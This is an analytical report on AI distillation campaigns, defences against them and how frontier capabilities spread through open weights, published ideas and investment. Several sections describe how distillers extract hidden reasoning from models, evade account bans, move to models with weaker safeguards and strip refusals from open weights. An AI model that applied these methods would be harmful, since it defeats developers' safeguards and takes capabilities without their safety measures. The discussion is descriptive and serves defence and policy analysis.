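In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The agencies say the Chinese government was probably aware of this. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy and say it has significantly shortened development times and reduced costs.

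Some dates in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3, but Sonnet 4.5 still came out after the period they give.

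The agencies also say that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 went on sale on June 9, and British and American government testers were assessing Kimi K3 in July, so Moonshot would have had a few weeks at most to do this. That is possible in the last stage of training, as MiniMax's quick change of target suggests. But the only distillation case Anthropic mentions involving its Fable or Mythos models is an attempt on Fable by Zhipu, which Zhipu gave up.

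These problems are a reason to be careful with the agencies' claims about which model was distilled from which. They don't undermine the basic accusation, which several companies have made from separate records.

### What China and the companies reply

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations on September 9. It said they had no factual or legal basis and that distillation is a neutral and widely used technique, as eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports. China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain its AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

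Nobody disputes that distillation itself is legitimate. Anthropic distils its own large models into smaller ones, and the three US agencies also describe the technique as useful and accepted. They object to the fake accounts, the stolen payment details and the use of outputs without permission. The ministry's point about neutrality doesn't address those objections.

DeepSeek gave a narrower answer during peer review of its R1 paper, which *Nature* published in September 2025. Its researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but accepted that the underlying model had learned from web pages, some of them written by AI. The reply concerns R1 and predates the campaigns that Anthropic later reported. Johnson asked Moonshot about OpenAI's accusation, but the article contains no response.

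Outsiders can't settle the question, because the accusers have kept most of their evidence private. Anthropic says it matched internet addresses, payment patterns and request data, and that some of the data pointed to specific researchers at DeepSeek and to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It says it is highly confident that it identified each company correctly. OpenAI also named Moonshot but gave no technical evidence, citing security reasons.

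### What 16 million exchanges would cost

The February campaigns would have been cheap for a company that trains frontier models. Anthropic didn't publish the length of the exchanges, but Lambert assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each, or roughly 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. Anthropic's Opus models cost $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens at the time.

A low estimate for 16 million exchanges is about $1.4 million. This assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange, four fifths of them input, such as the files and test results an agent has to read. The input for each exchange costs 4 cents and the output 5 cents. A high estimate is $10 million, assuming 25,000 tokens per exchange, all counted as output, for 62.5 cents each. Discounts and stolen payment cards would lower the actual bill, while resellers' fees could raise it. Neither estimate includes the cost of training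 the student model.

Even at the high estimate, the exchanges cost much less than paying people to write the same material. If a skilled programmer took an hour to write one worked example and earned $50 for it, that example would cost at least 80 times as much as one exchange.

The agencies call DeepSeek's quoted training cost of $5.6 million for V3 misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. On the same assumptions as above, the 150,000 DeepSeek exchanges in Anthropic's February report would cost between $14,000 and $94,000, which would hardly change the total. The 12.1 million exchanges from July 2026 would cost between $1.1 million and $7.6 million for only two weeks of use. Anthropic's February figures don't support the agencies' claim, though DeepSeek could have taken far more from other models without Anthropic knowing. The true cost of V3 was higher than $5.6 million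 in any case, because the quoted figure covers only the computing for the final training run, not the earlier research.

For the 190 million exchanges reported in September, the range is $17 million to $119 million.

### How much does distillation contribute?

Lambert, writing within a few days of Anthropic's February post, thought it exaggerated the effect of distillation. Lambert wrote that distillation can bring very large gains in areas where a laboratory lacks its own training system, and that 150 to 400 billion tokens could meaningfully improve a model's later training (post-training). Lambert's own team had used about 20 billion tokens of example answers in the post-training of an open model, Olmo 3. But Lambert expected DeepSeek's share to have a negligible effect, and didn't consider distillation a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' post-training.

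Lambert gives several reasons. Training on a teacher model's outputs sometimes makes the student model worse, and nobody can reliably predict when, so using transcripts to improve a model is itself a research problem. Much of the use is routine data processing that many models could do. Reinforcement learning, which the best models now depend on, requires a laboratory to use its own computing power. Lambert sees API access chiefly as a way for companies short of chips to obtain more computing power.

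Anthropic considers distillation more important, saying that the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It also uses this to defend export controls on chips, since large-scale distillation still requires advanced chips. Anthropic may be right, but it has a commercial interest in the question, which is a reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

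The controlled experiments mostly support the view that good traces are valuable. DeepSeek's comparison is the clearest, because both versions started from the same model and the one trained on R1's text did much better. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, reports a similar test that Anthropic ran with Claude Opus 4.8. A student trained on Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, while one trained on summaries of the reasoning scored 71.8%. OpenAI also found that students learned coding and defensive security work better from exact traces than from summaries, and the advantage remained after a little reinforcement learning.

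These experiments measure how much a teacher model improves one student model on a few tasks, not how far behind Alibaba or Moonshot would be without Claude. Both companies could generate data with their own models or with freely available ones. In February, the low volume of exchanges was a good reason to doubt that distillation mattered much, at least for DeepSeek, but DeepSeek now makes about 860,000 exchanges a day. Lambert's point about reinforcement learning still holds, and it is a reason not to call distillation the core of anyone's strategy. Distillation most likely supplies an important part of the later training, particularly for coding agents, and much less of everything else.

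The defences may provide a better test. If American developers have cut off most of the supply since the summer, companies that relied on it heavily should fall further behind in 2027. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was about six months behind OpenAI's models in June 2026, which can serve as a baseline. The test will be imperfect because the companies still have the data they collected earlier.

### Do safeguards survive distillation?

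Most of a teacher's safeguards don't reach the student. Blocking classifiers run separately on the developer's servers, so copying the teacher's answers doesn't copy the classifiers. The developer also trains the teacher to refuse dangerous requests, and the student could learn to do the same if the saved answers included refusals. But the competitor chooses which answers to keep, and can leave out refusals because they don't help teach a model to code.

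In February, Anthropic said distilled models were unlikely to retain safeguards, and in September it wrote more definitely that robust safeguards do not transfer. Its research also suggests that blocking questions about weapons doesn't prevent the problem. The company found that a student model could help people achieve dangerous biological or cyber capabilities even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects. General reasoning learned from coding problems can also be useful in a laboratory.

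The developer of a student model can still add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading AI developers, says the danger arises when someone copies a model's capabilities without replicating its safety measures. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 may resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, although Anthropic says its maker, Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), distilled Claude on a large scale. So weak safeguards in a distilled model reflect its developer's priorities at least as much as the training method. Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek all did badly in the Future of Life Institute's comparison.

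It is less clear how much of the teacher model's general conduct distillation copies. A student trained on millions of honest, careful answers probably picks up some of that behavior. Nobody has shown that it also picks up goals that hold under pressure, and a careless developer could easily change any such goals with later reinforcement learning.

### Hiding the reasoning

Developers now show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the complete trace. Anthropic's experiment gives a rough idea of how much this limits distillation. The teacher, Opus 4.8, scores about 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, though possibly under somewhat different conditions. The student trained on full traces finished about 8 points behind it, and the student trained on summaries scored 71.8%, about 17 points behind, so hiding the traces roughly doubled the gap. But 71.8% is still a good score, and it is hard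 to say how much that student learned from the summaries without knowing its score before training.

Hiding a model's reasoning traces doesn't work if distillers can get the model to repeat its reasoning in its visible output, which they have tried to do. According to Anthropic, one laboratory tested more than 12,000 different requests on Claude, then used the few that worked in a larger campaign.

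The newest defences seem to stop most of these attempts. In an internal OpenAI test, attacks extracted protected reasoning from GPT-6 Astra 54.0% of the time and from GPT-6.2 Astra 0.2% of the time (O’Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI now checks for leaked reasoning in what the model sends to outside tools, and discards the stored reasoning if a user edits an earlier part of the conversation. Anthropic has introduced a similar restriction on editing for API accounts created after August 31, 2026. It also uses classifiers to detect extraction attempts, and says they wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of requests.

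A low success rate in a test covers only the attacks the testers thought of. A distiller needs just one method that works repeatedly, and can use it until the developer notices. Partial leaks are also valuable. In experiments on maths problems, student models trained on only the first half of each trace kept about 91% of the performance of those trained on whole traces.

Hiding reasoning traces also hurts legitimate users. O'Shei objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need to see them when an agent works on its own for a long time, because strange reasoning is often the first sign that the agent is going wrong. Preventing distillation therefore conflicts with another safety aim, letting customers monitor their agents. The developer can still monitor the traces internally, but the customer, who knows what the agent was supposed to do, can't see them.

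### Account checks and spoiled data

Account bans are slow to stop an organised buyer. Just Security, a national security law journal, reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, new ones replaced them within hours. One reseller's network had more than 20,000 accounts at once. When Anthropic banned Alibaba's first group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly switched to a second group.

Anthropic has since tried to link suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them and ban those accounts together. It can require users to prove their identity if their accounts look resold or seem to operate from a country it doesn't serve. It has banned tens of thousands of accounts for distillation, some within two hours of their first attack. It sets tighter usage limits on accounts that keep trying to extract reasoning, and since September 24 it has charged for requests that its most accurate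 safeguards block. The charge makes experimenting more expensive, but it won't do much to deter distillers who pay with stolen cards.

Developers can also let distillers have the data but make it less useful for training. Choraria, Savani and Varshney (2026) describe methods that poison a model's reasoning traces so that a student model trained on them learns less, while the original model, the teacher, performs as well as before. The teacher usually has several reasonable ways to continue a sentence, and a poisoning method favours those that would teach a student the least while still leading to the right answer. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend a related measure, subtly altering responses to suspected distillers.

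Giving worse answers is harder to justify when the developer isn't sure who the user is, because a legitimate customer who gets slightly worse answers may never find out, and so can't complain as a wrongly banned customer could. The distiller may well find out. The agencies say that the Chinese companies already check the quality of what they collect for signs of such countermeasures. Summarised traces avoid most of this problem, since the developer can tell every customer about them.

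### What the 90 to 99% reduction measures

In October 2026, Anthropic estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that its new methods had reduced the data harvested by distillers by around 90% to 99%, which it called "early evidence". This estimate measures only the reasoning tokens that distillers extract, which Anthropic puts at 10 to 100 times lower than before, according to the Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026).

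The estimate leaves out final answers, summaries, grades, practice tasks and cleaned data, all of which distillers also use. It also excludes research help, such as SenseTime's use of Claude to run its training software. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, so a campaign that looked like ordinary use would be missing from both the before and after figures. The estimate also measures the data distillers get, which may fall much faster than the ability of the models they train.

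Diminishing returns make the difference between a 90% cut and a 99% cut important. If the 190 million exchanges reported in September had all contained reasoning, a 90% cut would leave 19 million, more than the February total. A 99% cut would leave 1.9 million, still over twice the number of samples DeepSeek used to train its distilled Qwen models. Many exchanges contained no reasoning, so the real numbers are lower. But Anthropic found that distillation can significantly improve a model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. A 90% cut might mainly force a distiller to choose its prompts more carefully, while a 99% cut would probably hurt it a lot.

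Distillers can also switch to other models or buy transcripts. Zhipu tried to copy Fable 5's cyber capabilities, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model, whose safeguards Zhipu's staff thought were weaker. SenseTime bought saved conversations from data vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' apps. Martindale thinks these purchases are much harder to stop than direct attacks. Restricting what new API accounts can do won't affect transcripts that are already for sale.

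Defending against distillation also costs a developer money. Anthropic says it has given up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic, as 许 reports. At the prices and input-output mix in the low estimate above, each trillion tokens is worth about $9 million. A developer that does nothing keeps the distillers as paying customers, while its competitors bear part of the harm. Anthropic has asked other developers and the companies that host their models to adopt similar defences, because otherwise distillers can move to whichever good model has the weakest protection.

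## What spreads through open weights, published ideas and investment?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back, whereas one that only sells access can close a rival's account and make the model harder to distil. The best open-weight models are roughly four to eight months behind the best closed ones, but they are probably good enough at coding to speed up a well-equipped laboratory's research. A rival would therefore get some of this help even if every careful developer refused to deal with it. It can also learn from papers, new employees and the fact that something works, and it may benefit from investment that other companies' success attracts.

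### Why a release can't be undone

Open weights are files that people can download, copy, run on their own or rented hardware, and pass on. The developer cannot see these users' requests or cut off their access. If the developer later discovers that the model is better at AI research than expected, it can stop hosting the files, but existing copies will remain.

A licence can forbid some uses, but to enforce it the developer would have to find out what someone does on private machines and then sue, possibly in another country. Some strong models have few such restrictions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, classifies the weights of Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 as unrestricted.

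Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that safeguards on open-weight models don't last. Anyone who downloads such a model can run it without the classifiers its developer uses to block requests. The model's own tendency to refuse lies in its parameters, and further training on examples of compliance can weaken that tendency at a tiny fraction of the original training cost. So a developer couldn't release the weights of a strong coding model and guarantee that it would always refuse to work on frontier AI.

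Users of open weights still have to pay for the chips to run them, an expense API customers don't have to think about. A laboratory that is short of chips must choose between running agents and running experiments, or pay a hosting company to run the agents.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI's main estimate, from May 2026, is that open-weight models are four months behind the best models. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest score on its Capabilities Index and found the most recent date on which the world's best model at the time was not significantly better. To allow for noise, Epoch resampled the benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher than the other model in at least 5% of the samples.

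That test is generous, and the lag grows to six months if the open model must score higher outright. For example, Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when Moonshot released it on April 20, 2026, which was still below the 153.5 scored by Google's Gemini 3 Pro, then five months old. The average gap over the period was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Other estimates of how far open models trail closed ones run from about three to eight months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the time since a closed model first matched an open model's score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives figures for particular skills. Semafor reports an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute, and FutureSearch, a forecasting company, cites one by CAISI.

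| What the test covered | Source | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Many benchmarks, January to May 2026 | Epoch AI | 4 (6 on the stricter test) |
| Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2, June 2026 | yaroslavvb | 3.4 |
| Cyber capabilities, August 2026 | UK institute, in Semafor | 4 to 7 |
| Furniture assembly from photos, September 2026 | Epoch AI | about 7 |
| Cyber capabilities, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Epoch AI | 6 to 7 |
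| CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, in FutureSearch | about 8 |

Public benchmarks probably overstate the capabilities of open models. CAISI found a lag of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, twice Epoch's average, in an evaluation that FutureSearch groups with those using benchmarks that are less public. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more to the public ones. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and useful than open ones with similar scores. For long agentic tasks, a lag of six or seven months is a safer assumption than four.

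The gap also doesn't seem to be closing. Epoch earlier estimated it at three months for January 2023 to October 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the gap closed briefly in 2024 and reopened in 2025.

All these figures measure past leads. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* discusses which date to assign to such a gap, using the example of OpenAI's o1-preview, whose score on one benchmark DeepSeek's R1 matched 4.3 months later. R1's release showed how long OpenAI's lead from September 2024 had lasted, but how long a lead gained today will last depends on what the trailing developers do next.

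### Can open-weight models speed up AI research?

Nobody seems to have measured how much faster an AI laboratory works with open-weight models alone, so the best way to estimate it is to compare those models with closed ones. If GLM-5.3 is as good at coding as it is at cyber work, it roughly matches the best closed models of March or April 2026. Anthropic's code figures for the first quarter of 2026 implied a research speed-up of about 1.6 times. A laboratory with Anthropic's chips and working habits might now get a similar speed-up from open weights, although 1.6 was already a high estimate and few laboratories have that many chips.

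Even so, it changes the offset calculation. In the running example, a rival that speeds up by a factor of 1.6 cuts the safety work from 48 months' worth to 30, and open weights alone could cause that loss without any sale by the careful developer. (The careful developer isn't entirely blameless, since some open-weight models owe part of their ability to distillation from closed ones.)

GLM-5.3 can do some demanding technical work. Epoch gave it security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This requires reading unfamiliar code, working out what a change implies and testing until something works. Research engineers spend much of their time on the same tasks.

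Older evidence on long tasks is less favorable to open models. A reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?* cites METR's measurement of Kimi K2 from November 2025, which put its time horizon at 58 minutes. That matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released more than eight months earlier. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone with access to Claude Opus 4.6 says they still sometimes use a small open model because it automates a lot of boring work but forces them to supervise it closely, which helps them keep understanding the code.

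Open-weight models are already popular. In July 2026, Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). This ranking overstates their share of all AI use, since most people who use Claude probably don't go through OpenRouter. Some open-weight models can also run without a data centre. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* puts the best models that fit on a single consumer graphics card a year or less behind the frontier.

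### Open research agents and training projects

A model needs software around it to run experiments, and much of that is open too. The Japanese company Sakana AI released an early example, The AI Scientist, in August 2024. It proposed ideas in machine learning, ran the experiments and wrote them up for less than $15 a paper. Sakana tried it with two closed models and two open-weight ones. The papers by the open-weight models, which are now very old, often lacked whole sections or results.

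The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released a simpler tool, autoresearch, in March 2026. It gives a coding agent a small program that trains a language model, and allows five minutes of training per experiment. The agent edits the program, keeps the edit if the trained model predicts text better, and otherwise discards it. In about two days, it tried some 700 changes to one of Karpathy's projects and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. The user chooses which agent to run, so an open-weight model can do the work, though perhaps not as well. Speeding up the training of a small model by this much is far from improving frontier training, but the agent found these gains in a program Karpathy had already tuned by hand.

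Open training projects also help by giving everyone a complete recipe for training a model. The Allen Institute for AI published the data and code for Olmo 3 as well as the weights. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Its developers used other models' outputs in training, so the saving doesn't all come from better methods.

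### How quickly a restricted ability becomes cheap

A developer may try to keep an ability away from rivals by charging a lot for it or selling it only to some customers. High prices don't work for long. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. That cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold per year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question.

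The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a level, at 66% per quarter, which would be 75-fold over a full year. Two years later, the decline has slowed to 32% per quarter, or 4.7-fold per year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors arrive. *The Price of Progress* (2025), an independent study, estimates a slower decline of 5- to 10-fold per year.

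The Claude agents that worked on weak-to-strong supervision used about $18,000 of computing. If the cost of such work fell 13-fold per year, the same project would cost about $1,400 after one year and just over $100 after two. With a fivefold yearly fall, it would cost $3,600 and then $720. Research projects may well get cheaper more slowly than answering benchmark questions does. A reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objected that open-ended work also involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and expected those costs to fall much less.

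GPT-5.6 Luna is cheap to use, but it is a closed model, so OpenAI can still refuse customers or block requests. Restricting an ability this way works until an unrestricted model reaches the same level, which takes well under a year at the current lag. After that, falling costs let smaller and smaller laboratories use the ability.

Falling prices for closed models do nothing to contain spillover, because a rival that can choose between cheap closed models and cheap open ones gets the research help either way. In *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, Tabarrok (2026) uses the same data to argue that the threat from open models is smaller than it appears, since closed models are also getting cheaper at any given level. That is a good argument about whether Anthropic and OpenAI can keep their customers, but it doesn't address spillover.

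### What spreads without the model

Competitors can learn from a product they have never used. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, it gave only a rough description of how the system worked. Within about seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 on a standard test on which AlphaFold 2 scored 90. Epoch estimates that the academics used about half as much computing power as DeepMind.

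OpenAI revealed little about how it had trained its reasoning model o1, but several laboratories had reasoning models of their own within months. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power that went into o1, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch has also heard informally that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement.

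Once one laboratory shows that something is possible, others know where to put their effort, and their managers are more willing to pay for it. Epoch compares this effect to that of the four-minute mile. ChatGPT had the same effect in China. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes how, after ChatGPT launched in November 2022, Chinese commentators asked why such breakthroughs weren't happening at home, and Chinese laboratories scrambled to build their own models. A developer can't sell a product without revealing that it can be built.

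People also carry knowledge between companies. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. California, where many of the leading laboratories are, doesn't enforce most agreements that bar people from joining a competitor. Researchers who change jobs still have a duty to keep trade secrets, but they remember which approaches failed, and that knowledge alone can save a new employer months of experiments. More researchers probably move to the leading companies than away from them. Junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, and between $100,000 and $200,000 at DeepSeek.

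Epoch doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' computing power, which is about what many Chinese and open-model developers have. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving its own models in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu use more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs, so they evidently still have much to work out for themselves. The leaders also read the followers' papers and can test what they learn on more chips.

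Followers can reach old levels of capability with much less computing power. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls about 60-fold per year on average, with a median of 16-fold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power could then match the leader's model about seven months later at the 60-fold rate, or ten months later at the 16-fold rate. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. This agrees only roughly with the estimates, because the fall in compute includes better data and distillation as well as better ideas.

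Models that speed up AI research probably also make ideas spread faster. An agent that can reproduce a paper from its code and data, as models now usually can on CORE-Bench, shortens the time between reading about a method and using it. An agent can also work unattended overnight, testing twenty guesses about how a competitor's product works. A laboratory could respond by publishing less, but other developers would then also learn less from its safety research.

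### How economists separate knowledge from rivalry

Economists have studied research spillovers for decades, and the main difficulty is that a company can learn from a competitor's research but can also lose customers to the better product that results. A simple comparison of one firm's research with another's profits mixes the two effects.

Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, separated them by measuring two kinds of closeness between American firms. Firms are close in technology if they patent in the same fields, and close in the market if they sell in the same industries. A chipmaker and a computer maker, for instance, may hold similar patents without competing for any customers. If *a*ₖ and *b*ₖ are the shares of two firms' patents that fall in field *k*, then

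closeness = Σ *a*ₖ*b*ₖ / √(Σ *a*ₖ² × Σ *b*ₖ²),

which is 0 for firms with no field in common and 1 for firms with the same mix. A firm with 80% of its patents in chips and 20% in software has a closeness of 0.94 to one that splits its patents 60 to 40. The same formula with shares of sales gives closeness in the market.

For each firm, the economists calculated two weighted totals of every other firm's accumulated research spending. The total weighted by closeness in technology measures the knowledge the firm could draw on, and the total weighted by closeness in the market measures the research it has to compete against. They then estimated how each total affects the firm's market value, patents and productivity. Because a promising new field might raise every firm's research and value at once, they also used changes in federal and state tax incentives, which alter research spending for reasons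 unrelated to a field's promise.

Bloom and colleagues found that knowledge spillovers were larger than the losses from rivalry, and that research returned at least twice as much to society as to the firm that paid for it. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) repeated the analysis with 1,985 firms and data up to 2015. An extra dollar of research returned 57.7% to society and 13.6% to the firm, a ratio of about four. The estimate of how much a firm's market value gains from others' knowledge is less certain, because it fell by two thirds when it was based on the tax changes.

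They also found that when a firm's competitors had done 10% more research, the firm spent 5.4% more on research relative to its sales, which looks a lot like racing.

Frontier AI developers work on nearly the same technology and sell to nearly the same customers, so both effects should be strong among them, but the size of the effects is harder to infer. Epoch cites an estimate that when firms with similar technology do 10% more research, a firm's market value rises by 2% to 3%, and thinks this is too small to close a tenfold gap in computing power. However, market value is a poor measure of research speed, and most of the firms studied were not AI developers. Economists usually see spillovers as a reason to subsidise research, because other firms benefit without paying, but spillovers are a problem here if the firms that benefit are careless with a dangerous technology.

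### Where the investment goes

Commercial success lets a developer buy far more computing power. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and its spending has grown about fourfold per year. Success on that scale encourages investors to back similar companies and chipmakers to build more factories, as Anthropic described in its risk report.

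Anthropic's spending may slow rivals in the short run, because chips are scarce and others can't use the ones Anthropic reserves. More supply comes later, but export controls keep much of it from Chinese developers. According to Epoch, Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre. Investors also don't fund every follower. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to have funding difficulties as early as late 2026, with the effect on their models showing three to nine months later.

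It is also hard to say how much of this investment any one developer causes. If Anthropic had never sold a model, OpenAI's revenue would still have persuaded many of the same investors. The industry as a whole probably helps competing developers a lot by attracting investment, but this is probably a small part of the effect of one more release.

### Could China restrict its open-weight models?

The strongest open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so China's government has more power over this channel than any American developer. In June 2026, Chinese officials began closed-door talks about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*. The options ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

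China's Ministry of Commerce led the talks, which involved Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu and covered both open and closed models. According to OECD's *China Considers Tighter Export Controls on AI and Semiconductor Technologies* (2026), the regulators wanted to keep the West from getting the technology, and were also considering controls on semiconductor technologies and important training data. Officials had not published any regulation when Gradient Flow described the talks, and Gradient Flow didn't expect Chinese open models to disappear soon.

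An export rule can't recall weights that people abroad have already downloaded, so it would affect only future releases. If China held back its best models, the open-weight lag would grow for everyone outside the country, but Chinese laboratories could still share those models with one another.

Companies may stop releasing open weights for their own reasons before they are required to. Alibaba already keeps its best models closed. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for open models in 2024, but the company has since moved towards closed ones, though it has promised open versions later. Baidu moved from closed to open models in 2025, citing DeepSeek's success.

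### The case for releasing weights

Open weights also speed up safety research, including outside the company that trained the model. A researcher with API access can see a model's answers, but one with the weights can also look at its internal activity, retrain it to have a hidden flaw and test whether an audit finds the flaw, or repeat an experiment years after the developer has withdrawn the model. In his 2024 essay, Zuckerberg made the related argument that models are safer when many people can examine them.

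Another argument for open weights is political. If only a few companies hold the best models, those companies decide who may use the models and for what, and a government can pressure them all at once. Open weights give universities, small companies and countries models that no supplier can switch off.

If a release sped up a rival as much as the sale in the earlier example did, total safety research would have to rise by about 14% to make up for the lost time. A widely used open model could plausibly lead to that increase, since many safety researchers work outside the leading companies and have no other way to study a strong model's internals.

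The trade-off depends heavily on how strong the model is. An open model that only equals existing ones gives rivals almost nothing new, and it can still be very useful to safety researchers if it comes with its training data, as Olmo 3 does. Releasing the best model in the world would immediately give the leader's main advantage to every laboratory with enough chips. Concentrated power is the hardest concern to address by releasing older models, because a company with this year's model would still have a large advantage over people using last year's.

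## Can a developer sell a model and forbid its use for building rivals?

A developer that keeps its weights private can choose its customers and set conditions on what they do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid customers to use their models to build competing ones. Anthropic also runs a classifier, a separate model that detects requests for help with this and passes them to a weaker version of Claude. The contracts let a developer close a known rival's account, but they do little against a buyer who hides its identity. The classifier can detect requests from these buyers too, but it probably slows a determined rival only slightly, because the weaker model is also good at this work.

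### What the contracts forbid

The table summarises the companies' terms for businesses and software developers as they stood in 2025.

| Developer | What the customer may not do | Whom the terms bind | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use the service to build a competing product or service, including by training a competing model, or help anyone else to do so | The customer, who also answers for its users | Suspend or end access |
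| OpenAI | Use outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | The customer, who also answers for its users | Suspend or end access |
| Google (Gemini API) | Use the service to develop models that compete with it, or try to extract the underlying model | The holder of the API account | Suspend or end access |

Anthropic's clause is the broadest. Claude writes, codes and searches, so many software companies sell something that competes with it. Cursor, a coding app that offers its users Claude, competes directly with Claude Code. The company doesn't enforce the clause against everyone it could cover, so customers have to guess which uses Anthropic will allow. OpenAI's clause is narrower and has exceptions. For example, a customer may use outputs to train a model that sorts or classifies data, as long as the customer doesn't sell that model or give it to others.

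All three clauses cover research help as well as distillation. Code that GPT writes is "output" under OpenAI's clause, even though the word suggests training data, so a rival that puts the code into its training software is using output to develop a competing model. The clauses apply equally to rivals with excellent safeguards and rivals with none.

Anthropic could forbid competing use and still expect other frontier developers to use Claude Opus 4.6, because a rival can be a customer for other purposes. The rival's lawyers may use Claude to summarise contracts, and its web team may use it to fix the company website. But an engineer with an account for permitted work can easily use the same account for forbidden work, and Anthropic sees only the requests.

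### Closing a rival's account

In June 2025, Anthropic showed how quickly it could act against a customer it could identify. After reports that OpenAI was about to buy the coding company Windsurf, Anthropic cut most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for the company to be selling Claude to OpenAI. OpenAI's purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf in July, and Anthropic restored the access.

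Anthropic then withdrew OpenAI's own API access, as *Wired* reported on August 1. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had been using its coding tools ahead of GPT-5's launch, in direct violation of its terms. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and dangerous prompts. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is standard practice and helps with safety, and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Later that month, the two companies published safety tests they had run on each other's models.

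The exception for testing is sensible, but a rival can use comparisons on coding tasks to find where its own model is weak, which helps its capabilities research. Closing OpenAI's account also seems to have done little to slow the company, which released GPT-5 about a week after the report. OpenAI lost little because it was a frontier developer with strong models of its own.

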